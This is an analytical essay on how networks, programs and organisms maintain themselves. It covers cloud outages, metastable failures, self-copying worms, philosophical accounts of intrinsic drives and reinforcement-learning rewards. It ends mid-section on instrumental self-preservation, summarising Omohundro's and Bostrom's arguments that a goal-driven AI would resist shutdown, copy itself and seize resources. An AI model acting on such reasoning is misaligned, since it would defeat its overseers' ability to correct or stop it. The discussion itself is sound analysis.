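Computer networks have several ways of coping with faults and congestion, and engineers chose the target of each. When a cable breaks, routers look for the shortest remaining path. Computers sending data over the Internet usually treat a lost packet as a sign of congestion, so they slow down and then gradually speed up, which keeps traffic close to what the network can carry. In data centres, monitoring programs regularly check each server and restart or replace any that do not respond.

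*Analyzing Metastable Failures* (2025), written by employees of a large cloud provider, credits such mechanisms with preventing or mitigating the vast majority of failures in the public cloud. But these mechanisms can repair only what their rules allow for, as an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, illustrates. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) explains the outage step by step.

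Many AWS services depend on a database called DynamoDB, which other computers find through DNS, the Internet's directory of names and addresses. A program called the Planner regularly makes a new list of addresses for DynamoDB. Three independent copies of a second program, the Enactor, enter the latest list in the directory, so that updates continue if one copy fails.

On 19 October 2025, one Enactor was running unusually late. It had checked that its list was newer than the one in use, but by the time it acted, a newer list was in use, and it replaced that list with its old one. Another Enactor was deleting old lists and deleted this one too, which left DynamoDB's main name in the region with no addresses. The inconsistency also blocked every Enactor from entering another list, so engineers had to restore the addresses by hand, about two and a half hours after the trouble began.

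The Enactors had only one method of repair, and the fault had disabled it, whereas Ashby's homeostat would have kept trying random settings. AWS later switched off this automation worldwide until its engineers could fix it.

### Programs that last by serving requests

Engineers can leave more of the outcome to selection. In *Management of Future Data Networks*, Roadknight and Marshall simulated a network whose nodes live and die like bacteria. Each node starts with random programs. Each program serves one kind of request and has a rule for accepting it, such as accepting only if the node is less than X per cent busy and fewer than Y requests are waiting. The values of X and Y also start at random.

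In Roadknight and Marshall's network, requests travel across a grid until they reach a node with a suitable program and room in its queue. The node earns energy for each request it serves and loses some energy in every cycle. If it accumulates enough, it copies itself to a nearby vacant place, and if it runs out, it dies. Busy nodes also attach programs to the requests they pass on, and quieter nodes pick these programs up. Roadknight and Marshall based this exchange on bacteria, which swap small pieces of DNA called plasmids.

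They then introduced a new service and demand for it. On average, the network needed about 660 rounds to serve 99 per cent of the requests. A second new service took about 1,960 rounds, perhaps because its programs had to displace others that already worked well. A service that earned no energy never spread, and when the researchers lowered the reward for an established service, the network dropped more requests for it.

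*The role of complex systems in the management of pervasive computing* (Marshall, Roadknight and Sacks, 2002) tested the same method on a week of real requests from six web caches. The method dropped fewer requests than either placing programs at random or copying each program towards the demand whenever somebody used it. Requests took longer than with copying, partly because many places on the grid stayed empty.

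No program in this network contains an instruction to survive, but the designers decided what earns energy, so a program lasts only if it does what they reward. They state that a fit colony is the ultimate goal. This shows that designers can make survival depend on usefulness, but it is weak evidence that a network would come to protect itself if nobody set the rewards. The results also come almost entirely from simulations, although Marshall and colleagues had begun a trial with 20 physical devices. In a later and more speculative paper, *Self-organisation for Survival in Complex Computer Architectures*, Polack (2010) suggested that global information systems might adopt a similar kind of survivability from natural systems such as the immune system.

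### Overloads that outlive their cause

A network can also keep itself in a state that nobody wants. In a metastable failure, a temporary fault pushes a system into a bad state that persists after the fault is gone. Bronson and colleagues named this pattern in *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (2021).

Suppose a service can handle 1,000 requests a second and receives 800. If a client gets no answer in time, it retries once. A brief fault makes every request time out, so demand rises to 1,600 a second. When the fault ends, the service again completes 1,000 requests a second, but the queue is so long that the answers arrive too late. By then the clients have already retried, so demand stays at 1,600 a second and the overload continues.

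Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, prove a general rule for when a system is safe from this. It always recovers once the fault ends if

load < normal capacity / maximum amplification.

The load is the number of new requests, excluding retries. Amplification is the factor by which retries and similar effects multiply demand or reduce capacity. Here amplification is 2, so the limit is 1,000 / 2 = 500.

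| New requests per second | Demand if all are retried | After a brief fault |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 800 | The service recovers |
| 600 | 1,200 | The overload continues |
| 800 | 1,600 | The overload continues |

Cutting the load from 800 to 600 would therefore not restore the service, although it handled 800 before the fault. Engineers have to cut the load below 500. The service can then work through its queue, answers arrive on time, the retries stop, and the load can return to 800. Charapko (2024) uses a nearly identical example with a load of 750. Daisyworld's white daisies likewise return only after the star has dimmed far below the brightness at which they died.

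If clients retried twice, the limit would fall to 333, and if they retried indefinitely, no load would be safe. Operators still run their systems above the limit because it is cheaper. Huang and colleagues give the example of a database that can answer 300 requests a second. Adding a cache, which stores recent answers and handles nine requests in ten, lets it support 3,000. If the cache fails, all 3,000 requests reach the database and time out. The cache fills only from successful answers, so it stays empty.

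Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports for metastable failures. They found 21 cases, some of them plausible rather than confirmed because the reports were vague, and added one from Twitter, where two of the researchers worked. The 22 cases came from 11 organisations, and one lasted over three days. Retries sustained more than half of them. At least four of the 15 major AWS outages in a decade were metastable failures.

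These numbers cannot show how common metastable failures are, because organisations mainly publish reports on serious incidents. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) describes them as a rare source of failure but a surprisingly common cause of widely reported cloud outages.

The AWS outage of 2025 included a failure that fits the definition. AWS rents out virtual machines, and a manager program must hold a current "lease" on each physical server before it can start new ones there. The leases ran out while DynamoDB was unreachable. When DynamoDB came back at 2.25 in the morning, the manager tried to renew them all, but there were so many that the attempts timed out before they finished. Each failure added another attempt to the queue. Although the original fault was over, the manager made no progress until engineers began limiting incoming work and restarting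 some of its machines at 4.14. It had all its leases again by 5.28.

An overload of this kind counts as passive persistence on the scale of responses to threat. It is an attractor, since the queue fills up again if engineers clear only part of it. But clients send retries at the same rate however much of the queue engineers clear. Unlike the ARPANET's faulty updates, the overload does not copy itself, because clients would send the new requests whatever else was in the queue. It also stops the service from working, so its persistence does not amount to the network's survival.

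### Repairs that work against one another

Brooker (2021) describes systems in this condition as "down but up", because the machines are running but the service is not. He quotes Bronson and colleagues' view that the root cause is the feedback loop rather than the event that set it off, because many events can lead to the same state.

Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* that this explanation still focuses too much on overload. They trace the problem to how components interact. Each component reacts to a shock by stabilising itself, but this destabilises another component, whose reaction destabilises the first. For example, it is sensible on its own for a client to retry a request, because that improves its chance of an answer. It is also sensible on its own for the server to keep working through its queue, but the queue includes repeats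 of requests that it has already served.

Their simulated server handles 35 requests per step and receives 30 new ones, while clients repeat any unanswered request every four steps. After a mild surge in demand, the system recovers. After a severe one, the backlog grows without limit, even once new requests have returned to 30 per step. The failure can disappear without any cut in load if the server handles new requests before retries, because it then has capacity left for five requests from the backlog at each step. The failure therefore depends on the order in which the server handles requests as well as on the retry loop.

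Overload is not essential either. Farahbakhsh and colleagues report an incident at a large gaming platform in which the number of active servers kept rising and falling. Something similar happened at AWS on the morning of the outage. Load balancers, which spread traffic across machines, began to fail their health checks because network settings had not yet reached some new machines. The automation removed healthy equipment from service, put it back when the next check succeeded, and then removed it again. This switching overloaded the checking system, so the automation removed more capacity. Engineers solved the problem by turning off automatic removal.

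In Dyke and Weaver's model, species with random effects on their environment often regulated it by accident. These incidents in real computer networks show that a network can also become unstable even when every part has a rule for staying stable. Self-repair in the components is therefore poor evidence that the whole network will last.

### The worms at Xerox PARC

Some programs have repaired and copied themselves across real networks because programmers wrote them to do so. At Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), more than 100 computers shared a local network, and many were idle at night. Shoch and Hupp used these machines to run computations that they called worms, after the "tapeworm" programs in a novel by John Brunner (*The "Worm" Programs Early Experience with a Distributed Computation*, 1982).

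A worm consisted of several segments, each on a different machine. The segments regularly sent one another status reports. If one stopped reporting for long enough, the rest treated it as failed, and one of them searched for an idle machine and loaded a copy of the program there. It could do this only if the other machine replied that it was free and accepted a request to restart. Many worms used only three or four machines, enough to survive the loss of one. Some ran for weeks, and one for more than a month.

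The worm repaired and copied itself in a real network, but it had an explicit goal. In the simplest version, each segment carried the number of machines the worm should have, and the worm replaced any that were missing.

The same goal explains how one worm got out of control. Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running overnight and returned to find that dozens of machines had crashed. When they restarted a machine, the worm took it over and it crashed again. They suspected that a copy of the program had become corrupted, so that each new segment crashed as it started. Because the worm never reached its full number of segments, the surviving ones kept taking over machines. The researchers stopped every worm with a special message they had prepared, but they were left with 100 crashed machines.

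Worms could also grow when a break in the network separated a worm's two segments. Each segment registered the other as lost and replaced it, so there were two worms when the connection returned. This growth came from an error in counting segments, though an observer who saw only the spread might have inferred a tendency to expand.

Shoch and Hupp responded with a "worm watcher", a program that could restrict a worm or shut it down if it grew too large. They also programmed each segment to stop if it kept having trouble receiving reports, on the assumption that the segment itself was the cause. This made the worm more stable, so survival-oriented behaviour in a whole may require some of its parts to shut themselves down.

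If corruption did cause the runaway worm, it was a kind of mutation, but it could not have started any evolution because the altered copies crashed before they could copy themselves.

### The Morris worm and Tierra on the Internet

In November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm that spread through the Internet to several thousand computers. When two copies were running on the same machine, one was usually supposed to stop, but Morris had programmed some copies to keep running regardless. Copies accumulated until many machines were too slow to use. Administrators disconnected computers, worked out how the program operated and distributed fixes within days.

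Morris designed the worm to resist removal, and it seems to have done much more damage than he expected. The worm did not evolve, and its copies all followed the same instructions, so once administrators understood one copy, they could stop the rest.

In the 1990s Tom Ray tried to bring evolution to networks deliberately. Tierra, his population of self-copying programs, had until then run on single machines. He proposed a reserve for digital organisms that would span many volunteers' computers. Each computer would run a simulated processor, and the organisms' code could run only on that processor, so they could move between participating computers but not spread to others. Ray hoped that a larger and more changeable habitat would lead to a rapid increase in complexity like the Cambrian explosion, when most major groups of animals first appear in the fossil record.

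Ray and his colleague Joseph Hart again began with a hand-written ancestor. Some of its processes gathered information about other machines, while others copied the program. Evolution changed how the programs used this information to choose where to go, but it did not produce the explosion of new abilities that Ray hoped for. A network with room to spread and real variation between machines was evidently not enough to keep new abilities evolving.

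### Why no wild program is known to have kept evolving

Malware (viruses, worms and other malicious software) looks at first like a better candidate because it copies itself in an environment that nobody controls, and defenders constantly remove it. Smith (2014), in *Malware "Ecology" Viewed as Ecological Succession*, compares 25 years of malware's history to one plant community replacing another on the same ground. Changes in the computing environment, competition between malware programs and improvements in antivirus software favoured different types at different times.

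That comparison deals with which types flourish, and it would hold even if people wrote every new type, as they apparently did. Iliopoulos, Ször and Adami (2011) report in *Darwin Inside the Machines* that attackers created more than 700,000 malicious programs in 2007, and that people had engineered all of them, as far as the three researchers knew. Many programs did change their own code as they spread, but this altered only their appearance and not their function, so a single defence that recognised what they did could stop every version.

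Malware already copies itself, but Iliopoulos and colleagues argue that selection has almost nothing to act on without variation in what the programs do. They knew of a few attempts to write malware that would evolve new functions, all of which had failed. In 2001 the novelist Peter Watts imagined an Internet full of evolving programs. In October 2024 he noted that it had still not come about (*Some People Just Want to Watch the Internet Burn*).

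One possible explanation is that computers copy too exactly. Biological copying steadily produces errors, while computers normally detect and correct theirs. This must slow evolution down, but it cannot be the whole explanation. Iliopoulos and colleagues describe a virus that was accidentally damaged in a part not needed for copying. It continued to spread, and most scanners no longer recognised it. An error in Microsoft Word also produced thousands of variants of document viruses, many of which could still copy themselves. Variation and selection have therefore both occurred in the wild by chance, but without a long series of changes that each build on the last.

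Lack of time is not a convincing reason either. Bacteria in one long laboratory experiment took about 31,500 generations to evolve the ability to use a new food, and malware could go through that many within weeks.

The effect of deletion by defenders depends on whether the copies differ. An effective defence can wipe out a population whose copies all behave in the same way, as happened to the Morris worm. If the copies differ, the same defence removes some and leaves others, which is the kind of pressure that produced avoidance in Avida. But Avida's population already had plenty of working variants. Defenders can stop evolution early, but their presence does not explain why malware varies so little to begin with.

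Fragile code is a better explanation. According to Iliopoulos and colleagues, the machine code of ordinary personal computers tolerates changes to only a fraction of a per cent of a program. In languages that researchers design for artificial life, from several per cent to several tens of per cent of mutations leave a working program. Evolution seems to work best when 10 to 40 per cent of mutations are neutral, because a lineage can then accumulate them until some combination proves useful.

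As a rough calculation, suppose a new function requires five changes in a row and the program must still work after each one. If 30 per cent of changes are harmless, about one series in 410 succeeds. If only 0.5 per cent are harmless, about one in 320 billion does.

New ways of copying evolved in Cicala and colleagues' Z80 soup, which shows that real machine code does not always prevent such evolution. But the soup's programs were tiny, and the later ones used so little of their code for copying that most changes did little harm. The soup also ran every program, however badly damaged, whereas a broken program on an ordinary computer usually crashes or never runs again.

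The remaining explanation is that people who write malware usually want to control it, as Watts (2024) points out. If a program evolved to be good at copying itself, selection would not preserve its ability to steal credit-card numbers, and it could well lose that ability. Roadknight and Marshall avoided this problem by rewarding their programs only for useful work, but a malware author cannot do this once a program is running on other people's machines. Watts offers this explanation as a writer's opinion, without data, and acknowledges that it does not cover vandals who only want to cause damage. They would not mind losing control, and he is surprised that none of them seems to have released evolving code.

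Fragile code helps fill that gap. A vandal who let ordinary machine code mutate would get mostly broken programs, and could write the next version by hand much faster. Together, the two explanations account for the absence better than either does alone, but neither barrier is permanent. Iliopoulos and colleagues argued that malware could in principle evolve if its changes acted on whole functions instead of single instructions, although they thought most results might be harmless. AI models that write working code can make changes of that size, so fragile code may be a weaker safeguard now than it was at the time of that paper.

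## When is self-maintenance a drive of the system's own?

The worm programs at Xerox PARC replaced lost segments because their programmers had specified how many segments a worm should have. A bacterium also replaces its parts, but nobody instructed it to. Philosophers, biologists and physicists give different accounts of what makes a drive a system's own, and whether the bacterium has a drive that the worm lacked depends on which account one accepts.

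Three cases help to compare them: a thermostat that keeps a room at 20 °C, a self-copying program like those that arose in the BFF soup, and the bacterium *E. coli*. *E. coli* swims roughly straight for about a second, then tumbles and sets off in a random new direction. It tumbles less often while the sugar around it is increasing, so it drifts towards the source even though it cannot steer.

### Systems that produce themselves

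In his *Critique of Judgement* (1790), Immanuel Kant argued that people cannot make sense of organisms without thinking of them as having purposes. Many later biologists took this to mean that organisms only behave as if they had purposes, and that natural selection explains the appearance. In *Life after Kant*, Weber and Varela (2002) argue instead that the purposes are real. They start from autopoiesis, or self-production, an idea that Francisco Varela and his fellow biologist Humberto Maturana developed in the early 1970s.

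An autopoietic system is a network of processes that make and break down components. The components in turn must

1. continuously regenerate the network that produces them, and
2. make the system a distinguishable unit in the domain in which it exists.

The standard example is a living cell. Reactions inside the cell build its membrane, and the membrane holds the chemicals together so that the reactions can continue. A thermostat doesn't qualify, because a factory made its parts and the thermostat cannot make new ones.

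Weber and Varela draw on the philosopher Hans Jonas to get from self-production to purpose. Unlike a rock, which lasts by keeping the same matter, an organism keeps its form only by constantly exchanging matter with its surroundings. It exists only as long as it stays active, so things can go well or badly for it. Sucrose, for instance, becomes food only when a bacterium uses it to keep going. Weber and Varela conclude that every organism has a basic purpose of maintaining its own identity, by which they don't mean lasting as long as possible. Jonas remarked that life should never have started if permanence were what mattered.

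The weak point is the step from "it must act in order to exist" to "it has a purpose". A candle flame also keeps itself going, since its heat melts and vaporises the wax that feeds it, but hardly anyone would say it has a purpose. *On the naturalisation of teleology* (2022) makes a similar objection, arguing that non-living autocatalytic processes, in which the products of a chemical reaction speed up the same reaction, also fit the definition of autopoiesis.

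Matteo Mossio, Alvaro Moreno and others have developed a stricter version, the organisational view. They define a constraint as something that shapes a process without being used up by it. An enzyme, for example, speeds up a reaction and comes out unchanged. A system has organisational closure if its constraints depend on one another for their production and upkeep. In a cell, enzymes help to build the membrane, and the membrane keeps in the materials for new enzymes. A flame has no set of parts that maintain one another in this way.

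On the organisational view, a part's function is its contribution to an organisation that in turn maintains the part. The heart's function is to pump blood because pumping keeps the body alive, and the body keeps the heart alive. Hermida and Okasha instead look to the past, asking which effect explains why a trait evolved or lasted. According to *With Kant, Beyond Kant*, closure fits mechanism and purpose into one network of causes. How agency relates to evolution is less clear, and *What is Agency?* (Virenque and Mossio, 2023) lists it among the challenges for the organisational view.

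*A Matter of Time* finds that many theories of life have independently arrived at some form of closure. It reserves full agency for systems with closure, but allows for weaker forerunners. Its list of closed systems includes Ashby's homeostat, which is surprising because the homeostat restores the positions of its magnets but cannot make a magnet or a switch.

### Acting before it is too late

Di Paolo (2005), in *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency*, argues that self-production is not enough to make self-maintenance a system's own drive. A cell either still produces itself or has stopped, so self-production can explain why death is bad for the cell, but not why a shortage of sugar is worse than plenty if the cell would survive both. A cell could also last by being tough, without responding to anything.

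Di Paolo therefore adds adaptivity. An adaptive system detects whether its state is moving towards or away from the limit of what it can survive. It then acts to slow or reverse any movement towards that limit before reaching it.

Suppose a cell dies when its energy reserve reaches zero. The reserve is at 40 units and falls by 2 a minute, so the cell has 20 minutes left. A cell that only produces itself carries on as before until the reserve is gone, whereas an adaptive cell changes how it swims while it still has, say, 30 units. This requires the cell's activity to depend on whether the reserve is falling towards zero, but it doesn't require any concept of death.

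By this standard the homeostat is not adaptive, because its switches do not move until an essential variable has crossed a limit. It can then try another setting only because crossing the limit does it no harm, whereas an organism that waited until its energy ran out would be unable to try again.

### Goals as a way of predicting

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett started from the observer instead. An observer who takes what he called the intentional stance treats a thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicts that it will act to get what it wants. Most people predict a chess computer's moves this way, expecting it to protect its queen even though they know nothing about its code. In Dennett's view, a thing really does have goals if such predictions are reliable and the observer could not easily make them in another way.

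This condition keeps the idea from applying to everything. Dennett pointed out that one could explain why a lectern stays put by supposing that it wants to be exactly where it is. The prediction is correct, but everybody could already make it without that supposition. A rock does not have the goal of lasting for the same reason.

Dennett saw no deep difference between a system's own goal and a goal that somebody installed in it. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he imagined a person who wants to hibernate until the 25th century and builds a robot to look after the capsule. The robot must find energy, avoid danger and deal with events that its builder could not foresee. Dennett argued that if the robot's goals are really its builder's, then our goals are not our own either, because natural selection built people in much the same way, as machines for preserving genes.

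Weber and Varela would again call this "as-if" purpose. Dennett's argument shows that having a designer doesn't by itself make a goal unreal, but it leaves open Di Paolo's question of whether anything is good or bad for the robot itself. A robot with no metabolism could stay switched off for a century without being harmed.

### Information that a system needs

In *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018) take a more experimental approach to identifying which information about its surroundings a system needs to keep existing. A researcher scrambles the correlations between the system and its surroundings, changes nothing else, and checks whether the system becomes less able to keep existing.

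Let x₀ be the state of the system at the start and y₀ the state of its surroundings. Normally the two are correlated, with joint probabilities p(x₀, y₀). Scrambling replaces these with p(x₀) p(y₀), which leaves each side as common as before but removes any connection between them. The value of the information is then

ΔV = V(actual) − V(scrambled),

where V is the system's viability, or "degree of existence", at some later time.

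Kolchinsky and Wolpert give three examples. Swapping rocks between fields hardly changes how many turn to dust within a year, so ΔV is close to zero. Moving a hurricane to another stretch of warm ocean also makes little difference to whether it lasts another hour, although a hurricane needs a constant flow of energy. But a bird that has hidden food and is then moved to a strange forest is more likely to die, because its memories no longer match where food is. ΔV can also be negative. A mutant bacterium that sensed sugar and swam away from it would do better without the information.

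Their worked example is an agent in a row of five places, starting at place 3, the middle one. Food is equally likely to be in any of the five, and the agent knows where it is. The agent moves towards the food and eats as soon as it is within one step. If it goes too long without eating, it dies.

Knowing which of five equally likely places holds the food takes log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits. But if the food is at 2, 3 or 4, the agent can eat at once, so it gains nothing from telling those three apart. It only needs to know whether the food is at the left end, at the right end or nearby. With probabilities of 1/5, 1/5 and 3/5, that takes about 1.37 bits. The remaining 0.95 bits make no difference to its survival.

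If someone scrambles the information, the agent heads for a random place. It still eats whenever the food is nearby, which is 60 per cent of the time. When the food is at one end, the agent eats only if its random target is that end or the place next to it, which happens 40 per cent of the time. Its chance of eating is therefore 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.76. If V is the chance of eating, ΔV = 1 − 0.76 = 0.24.

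Kolchinsky and Wolpert usually measure viability as negative entropy, which is high when a system keeps to a few of its possible states. They do so partly because living arrangements are so rare. By one estimate, only about one in 2^46,000,000 ways of arranging the atoms of an *E. coli* makes a living cell. A system whose state is very uncertain is therefore almost certainly dead. On this measure, the food-seeker's information is worth about 22 bits.

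Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents*, applied the idea to a forager that crosses a square, burning fuel as it moves, and turns only when it senses food. They added noise to its sense of direction and simulated 10,000 foragers at each of 200 noise levels. Noise had almost no effect on the foragers' expected lifetime until it passed a threshold, beyond which their expected lifetime dropped sharply.

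The reason is partly geometrical. If a forager can sense food ten times as far away as it can reach, it will pass close enough to eat if its heading is off by less than about 6 degrees. It needs about five bits of information about direction, and any more precision is useless. *The Physics of Life* (2025) describes proposals to look for similar thresholds in synthetic cells, which researchers can program to respond to particular chemical signals.

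Sowinski and colleagues say that viability comes from the system itself and not from an outside observer. Kolchinsky and Wolpert say, more cautiously, that the scientist chooses the viability function. Kolchinsky and Wolpert seem to be right, because although the forager's own movements determine how long it lives, the researchers chose to measure lifetime. If they had measured distance travelled instead, they could have used the same calculation to identify information that helps the forager travel. ΔV can therefore show that a system uses information to stay in existence, but not that staying in existence is the system's purpose.

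### Resisting surprise

The free energy principle, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston has developed since the mid-2000s, covers the most systems of all. It starts from surprise, a technical term for how improbable a state is for a given kind of system:

surprise = −log₂ p(state).

A state that a system is in half the time has a surprise of 1 bit, and a state that it is in 1/1,024 of the time has a surprise of 10 bits. A fish is nearly always in water, so being on land is very surprising in this statistical sense. Surprise averaged over time equals entropy, so anything that keeps to a limited range of states keeps its average surprise low.

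An organism usually cannot calculate its surprise, because too many hidden causes could lie behind what it senses. Friston's free energy is a quantity that it could in principle calculate and that is never lower than the surprise:

free energy = surprise + error in the system's estimate of the hidden causes.

A system can reduce its variational free energy by improving its estimate of what causes its sensory input, or by acting so that it senses what it expects. Under the free energy principle, anything that stays distinct from its surroundings over time will look as if it is reducing free energy in these ways.

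An obvious objection is that this description fits too many things, including a rock, which also stays within a narrow range of states. In 2020 Manuel Baltieri and colleagues showed that the same mathematics can describe the Watt governor, a pair of spinning weights that regulates a steam engine's speed, although few people would say it has expectations. If the description fits everything that persists, it can't be used as evidence that a system has a drive to persist.

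Friston and his supporters reply that the free energy principle is not meant to distinguish living things from non-living ones. They compare it to the principle of least action in physics, which describes how a ball flies without implying that the ball has a plan. Researchers use the free energy principle to model particular systems, and experiments can show that a model is wrong. Supporters also distinguish systems that act on their surroundings from inert ones.

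This is a good defence of the principle, but it means the principle alone cannot identify an intrinsic drive. Any distinction between a rock and a bacterium has to come from the details of the model. Kolchinsky and Wolpert also measure existence by low entropy, but they can tell the two apart because they add an intervention that scrambles each one's surroundings. This makes no difference to the rock, but the bacterium may starve because it senses sugar in the wrong places.

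### Three cases, four verdicts

The table applies each view to the thermostat, the self-copying program and the bacterium.

| View | Thermostat | Self-copying program | Bacterium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autopoietic and organisational | No purpose of its own, since it makes none of its parts | Usually no, since it copies its code but does not make the machine that runs it | A purpose of its own, which is to keep producing itself |
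| Dennett | A simple goal, but about the room and not its own survival | A goal of copying itself, if that predicts more easily than reading the code | Goals such as finding food and staying alive |
| Kolchinsky and Wolpert | Almost no information that it needs to survive | None in the simplest replicators, some in programs that respond to danger | Information about where the sugar is |
| Friston | Resists surprise | Resists surprise | Resists surprise |

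The views disagree most about self-copying programs. A BFF replicator that runs first overwrites any partner, and the soup pairs programs at random, so the replicator has no useful information about its partners to scramble, and ΔV is about zero. But the Avida programs that stopped copying themselves on the test inputs did rely on information. Breaking the link between those inputs and the test would have made the programs copy themselves at the wrong times, and the system would have deleted more of them.

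On the organisational view, even the Avida programs have no purpose of their own, because people supply the processor, the memory and the electricity. Defenders of closure accept that every organism takes in matter and energy from outside, as a bacterium takes in sugar, but they care about where the constraints come from. The bacterium makes its own enzymes and membrane, whereas people supply the processor and interpreter that do comparable work for the program.

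Someone could also argue that a population of replicators meets Weber and Varela's definition, which requires a system to be a unit "in the domain in which" it exists. A program exists in a computer's memory rather than in the world of chemistry, and there the population does keep producing the code that produces more replicators. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) rejects any such extension of the definition. It argues that a physical process counts as a computation only because an observer interprets it that way, so no computation can have standards of its own. That may be true of what a program's symbols mean, but it is less convincing about copying, because once the machine is running, a replicator overwrites its neighbours whether or not anybody interprets the result. A stronger reason to deny that the BFF replicator is autopoietic is that it does not maintain itself, since it makes copies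 but does nothing to repair damage to its own code.

A system may have its own drive to maintain itself even when others look after it. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Freestone describes bacteria that live in the light organ of the Hawaiian bobtail squid, where their glow hides the squid's silhouette from predators below. The bacteria depend on the sugar the squid feeds them, but they still build their own enzymes and membranes.

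Freestone uses this and other examples to argue that self-perpetuation is the only thing in nature that deserves to be called a goal, because whatever fails to perpetuate itself disappears. He admits that this is a tautology, but he also confuses lasting with acting in order to last. A program can run for years because its operators find it useful, even though none of its own activity contributes to its upkeep.

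When something else maintains a system, a researcher also has to ask which of the two holds the information. Kolchinsky and Wolpert mention the artificial pancreas, a device that measures a person's blood sugar and delivers insulin. Scrambling its measurements would endanger the person, but the device holds the information. Likewise, when a data centre's monitoring program restarts servers, the program holds the information. Someone who recorded only how long the software on those servers kept running might credit that software with maintenance that the monitoring program performs.

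Some cases are intermediate. For example, the programs in Roadknight and Marshall's network earned the energy that kept their nodes alive, but they made none of the machinery. *A Matter of Time* might class them as weak forerunners of agency, which seems more accurate than simply saying that the drive is or isn't their own.

### What "intrinsic motivation" means in reinforcement learning

In AI research, "intrinsic" usually has a different meaning. Reinforcement learning trains an agent by giving it a numerical reward, such as points in a game, and adjusting its behaviour to earn more. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) calls a reward intrinsic if it depends only on what the agent observes during its lifetime, not on hidden facts about its environment.

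Curiosity is the best-known example. One version rewards an agent for reaching situations it predicts badly, so that it explores. Pure noise can trap such an agent because noise never becomes predictable. Another version therefore rewards learning progress, which is how much the agent's predictions improve.

Empowerment rewards influence over the future instead. The empowerment of a state s is

E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s),

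where I is the amount of information that the agent's action A carries about the next state S′, and the maximum is over all ways of choosing actions. Suppose an agent on a grid can move up, down, left or right. In an open cell, its four actions lead to four different cells, so empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. In a corner, two of the actions run into a wall and leave it where it is, so there are only three outcomes and empowerment is about 1.58 bits.

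Designers write these rewards, so they are explicit goals in the sense used here, even though they need no information from outside. None of them is defined in terms of survival, but they can still affect it. An agent that has stopped working cannot influence anything, so its empowerment is zero, and an agent that seeks empowerment has a reason to keep working. But it would be protecting itself for the sake of the reward. An agent that seeks novelty might walk into danger because the danger is new to it.

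Intrinsic rewards do not guarantee increasingly complex behaviour either. Belikov points out that an agent may settle in a small area where it can easily switch between many states. He proposes an experiment in which limited energy makes otherwise stable habits unsustainable, but it has no results so far. The experiment could show whether scarcity pushes agents out of such habits, although somebody would still have chosen the agents' reward.

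### An evolved motivation and a given need

An older simulation shows how a motivation can evolve even when the need behind it is fixed. In *Alife Model of Evolutionary Emergence of Purposeful Adaptive Behavior*, Burtsev, Red'ko and Gusarev placed 200 agents in a row of 900 cells where patches of grass appeared at random. An agent could rest, move, jump, eat or mate. Each action used energy, and an agent died when its energy ran out.

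A small neural network chose each agent's actions. It had seven inputs about the agent's surroundings and two about its internal state, which the researchers called motivations:

- the motivation to find food, M_E = max[(R₀ − R)/R₀, 0];
- the motivation to mate, M_R = min[R/R₁, 1].

R is the agent's energy, R₀ is an ideal level, and R₁ is half of R₀. An agent with 20 per cent of the ideal energy has a food motivation of 0.8 and a mating motivation of 0.4. At 60 per cent, food motivation falls to 0.4 and mating motivation rises to 1.

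The motivations had no effect at first, because Burtsev and colleagues set the weights on both inputs to zero. Instead, they gave every agent three starting instincts: to eat grass it could see, to try to mate with a neighbour, and to jump away when neighbours hemmed it in on both sides. Children inherited a mixture of their parents' weights with small random changes. The researchers then compared populations that could evolve to use the motivations with populations that had those inputs switched off.

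| Chance of new grass in a cell at each step | With motivations | Without motivations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2,000 | Died out | Died out |
| 1 in 200 | Survived | Died out |
| 1 in 20 | Survived, with a larger population | Survived |

Without motivations, agents tried to mate whenever they saw a neighbour, however hungry they were. Mating used 20 times as much energy as resting, and parents passed a child as much energy as five portions of grass provided. With motivations, the agents evolved to suppress mating when their energy was low and to seek it when their energy was high. Nobody wrote this rule or rewarded it directly, but it spread because agents that followed it left more descendants.

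Burtsev and colleagues describe their result as the emergence of purposeful behaviour. That is accurate for the link between an agent's energy and its choices, which evolved. But the researchers specified the two needs, the formulas that measured them and the inputs that delivered them to the network, so evolution only had to select networks that used these signals.

A stronger test would be to give the agents a dozen unlabelled internal variables, only some of which affect their survival, and see which come to control their behaviour. If the agents evolved to protect the variables that mattered, evolution would have determined what they need as well as how they act on those needs. The programmers would still have decided that an agent without energy dies, whereas a bacterium without energy dies because of its chemistry.

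## How does protecting oneself for the sake of a goal differ?

Instrumental self-preservation, or protecting oneself for the sake of another goal, requires an explicit goal, although that goal need not include survival. It doesn't require a metabolism or a history of selection.

Omohundro (2008), a computer scientist, imagined a robot whose only goal is to play chess. He argued that without special precautions it would resist being turned off, copy itself to other machines and take resources without regard for anyone's safety. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he argued more simply that a robot with the goal of playing good chess should try to stay on, because it can't play when it is off.

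In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) uses the term instrumental convergence for the claim that agents with many different final goals, meaning goals they pursue for their own sake, have reason to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as staying in existence and acquiring resources. An agent whose goal extends into the future can usually help achieve it if the agent still exists then, so it has a reason to survive even if it places no value on its own survival.

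Omohundro calls such tendencies "drives" and says they will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom thinks the word is misleading, because most people have good reasons to file a tax return but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. Omohundro's drives are instrumental and not intrinsic.

### What the argument presupposes

The argument applies only to an agent that meets three conditions:

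1. Its goal depends on what happens after the moment when someone might shut it down.
2. It has a model of the world in which shutdown can happen and would affect the goal.
3. It can make shutdown less likely, at a cost that is lower than the benefit.

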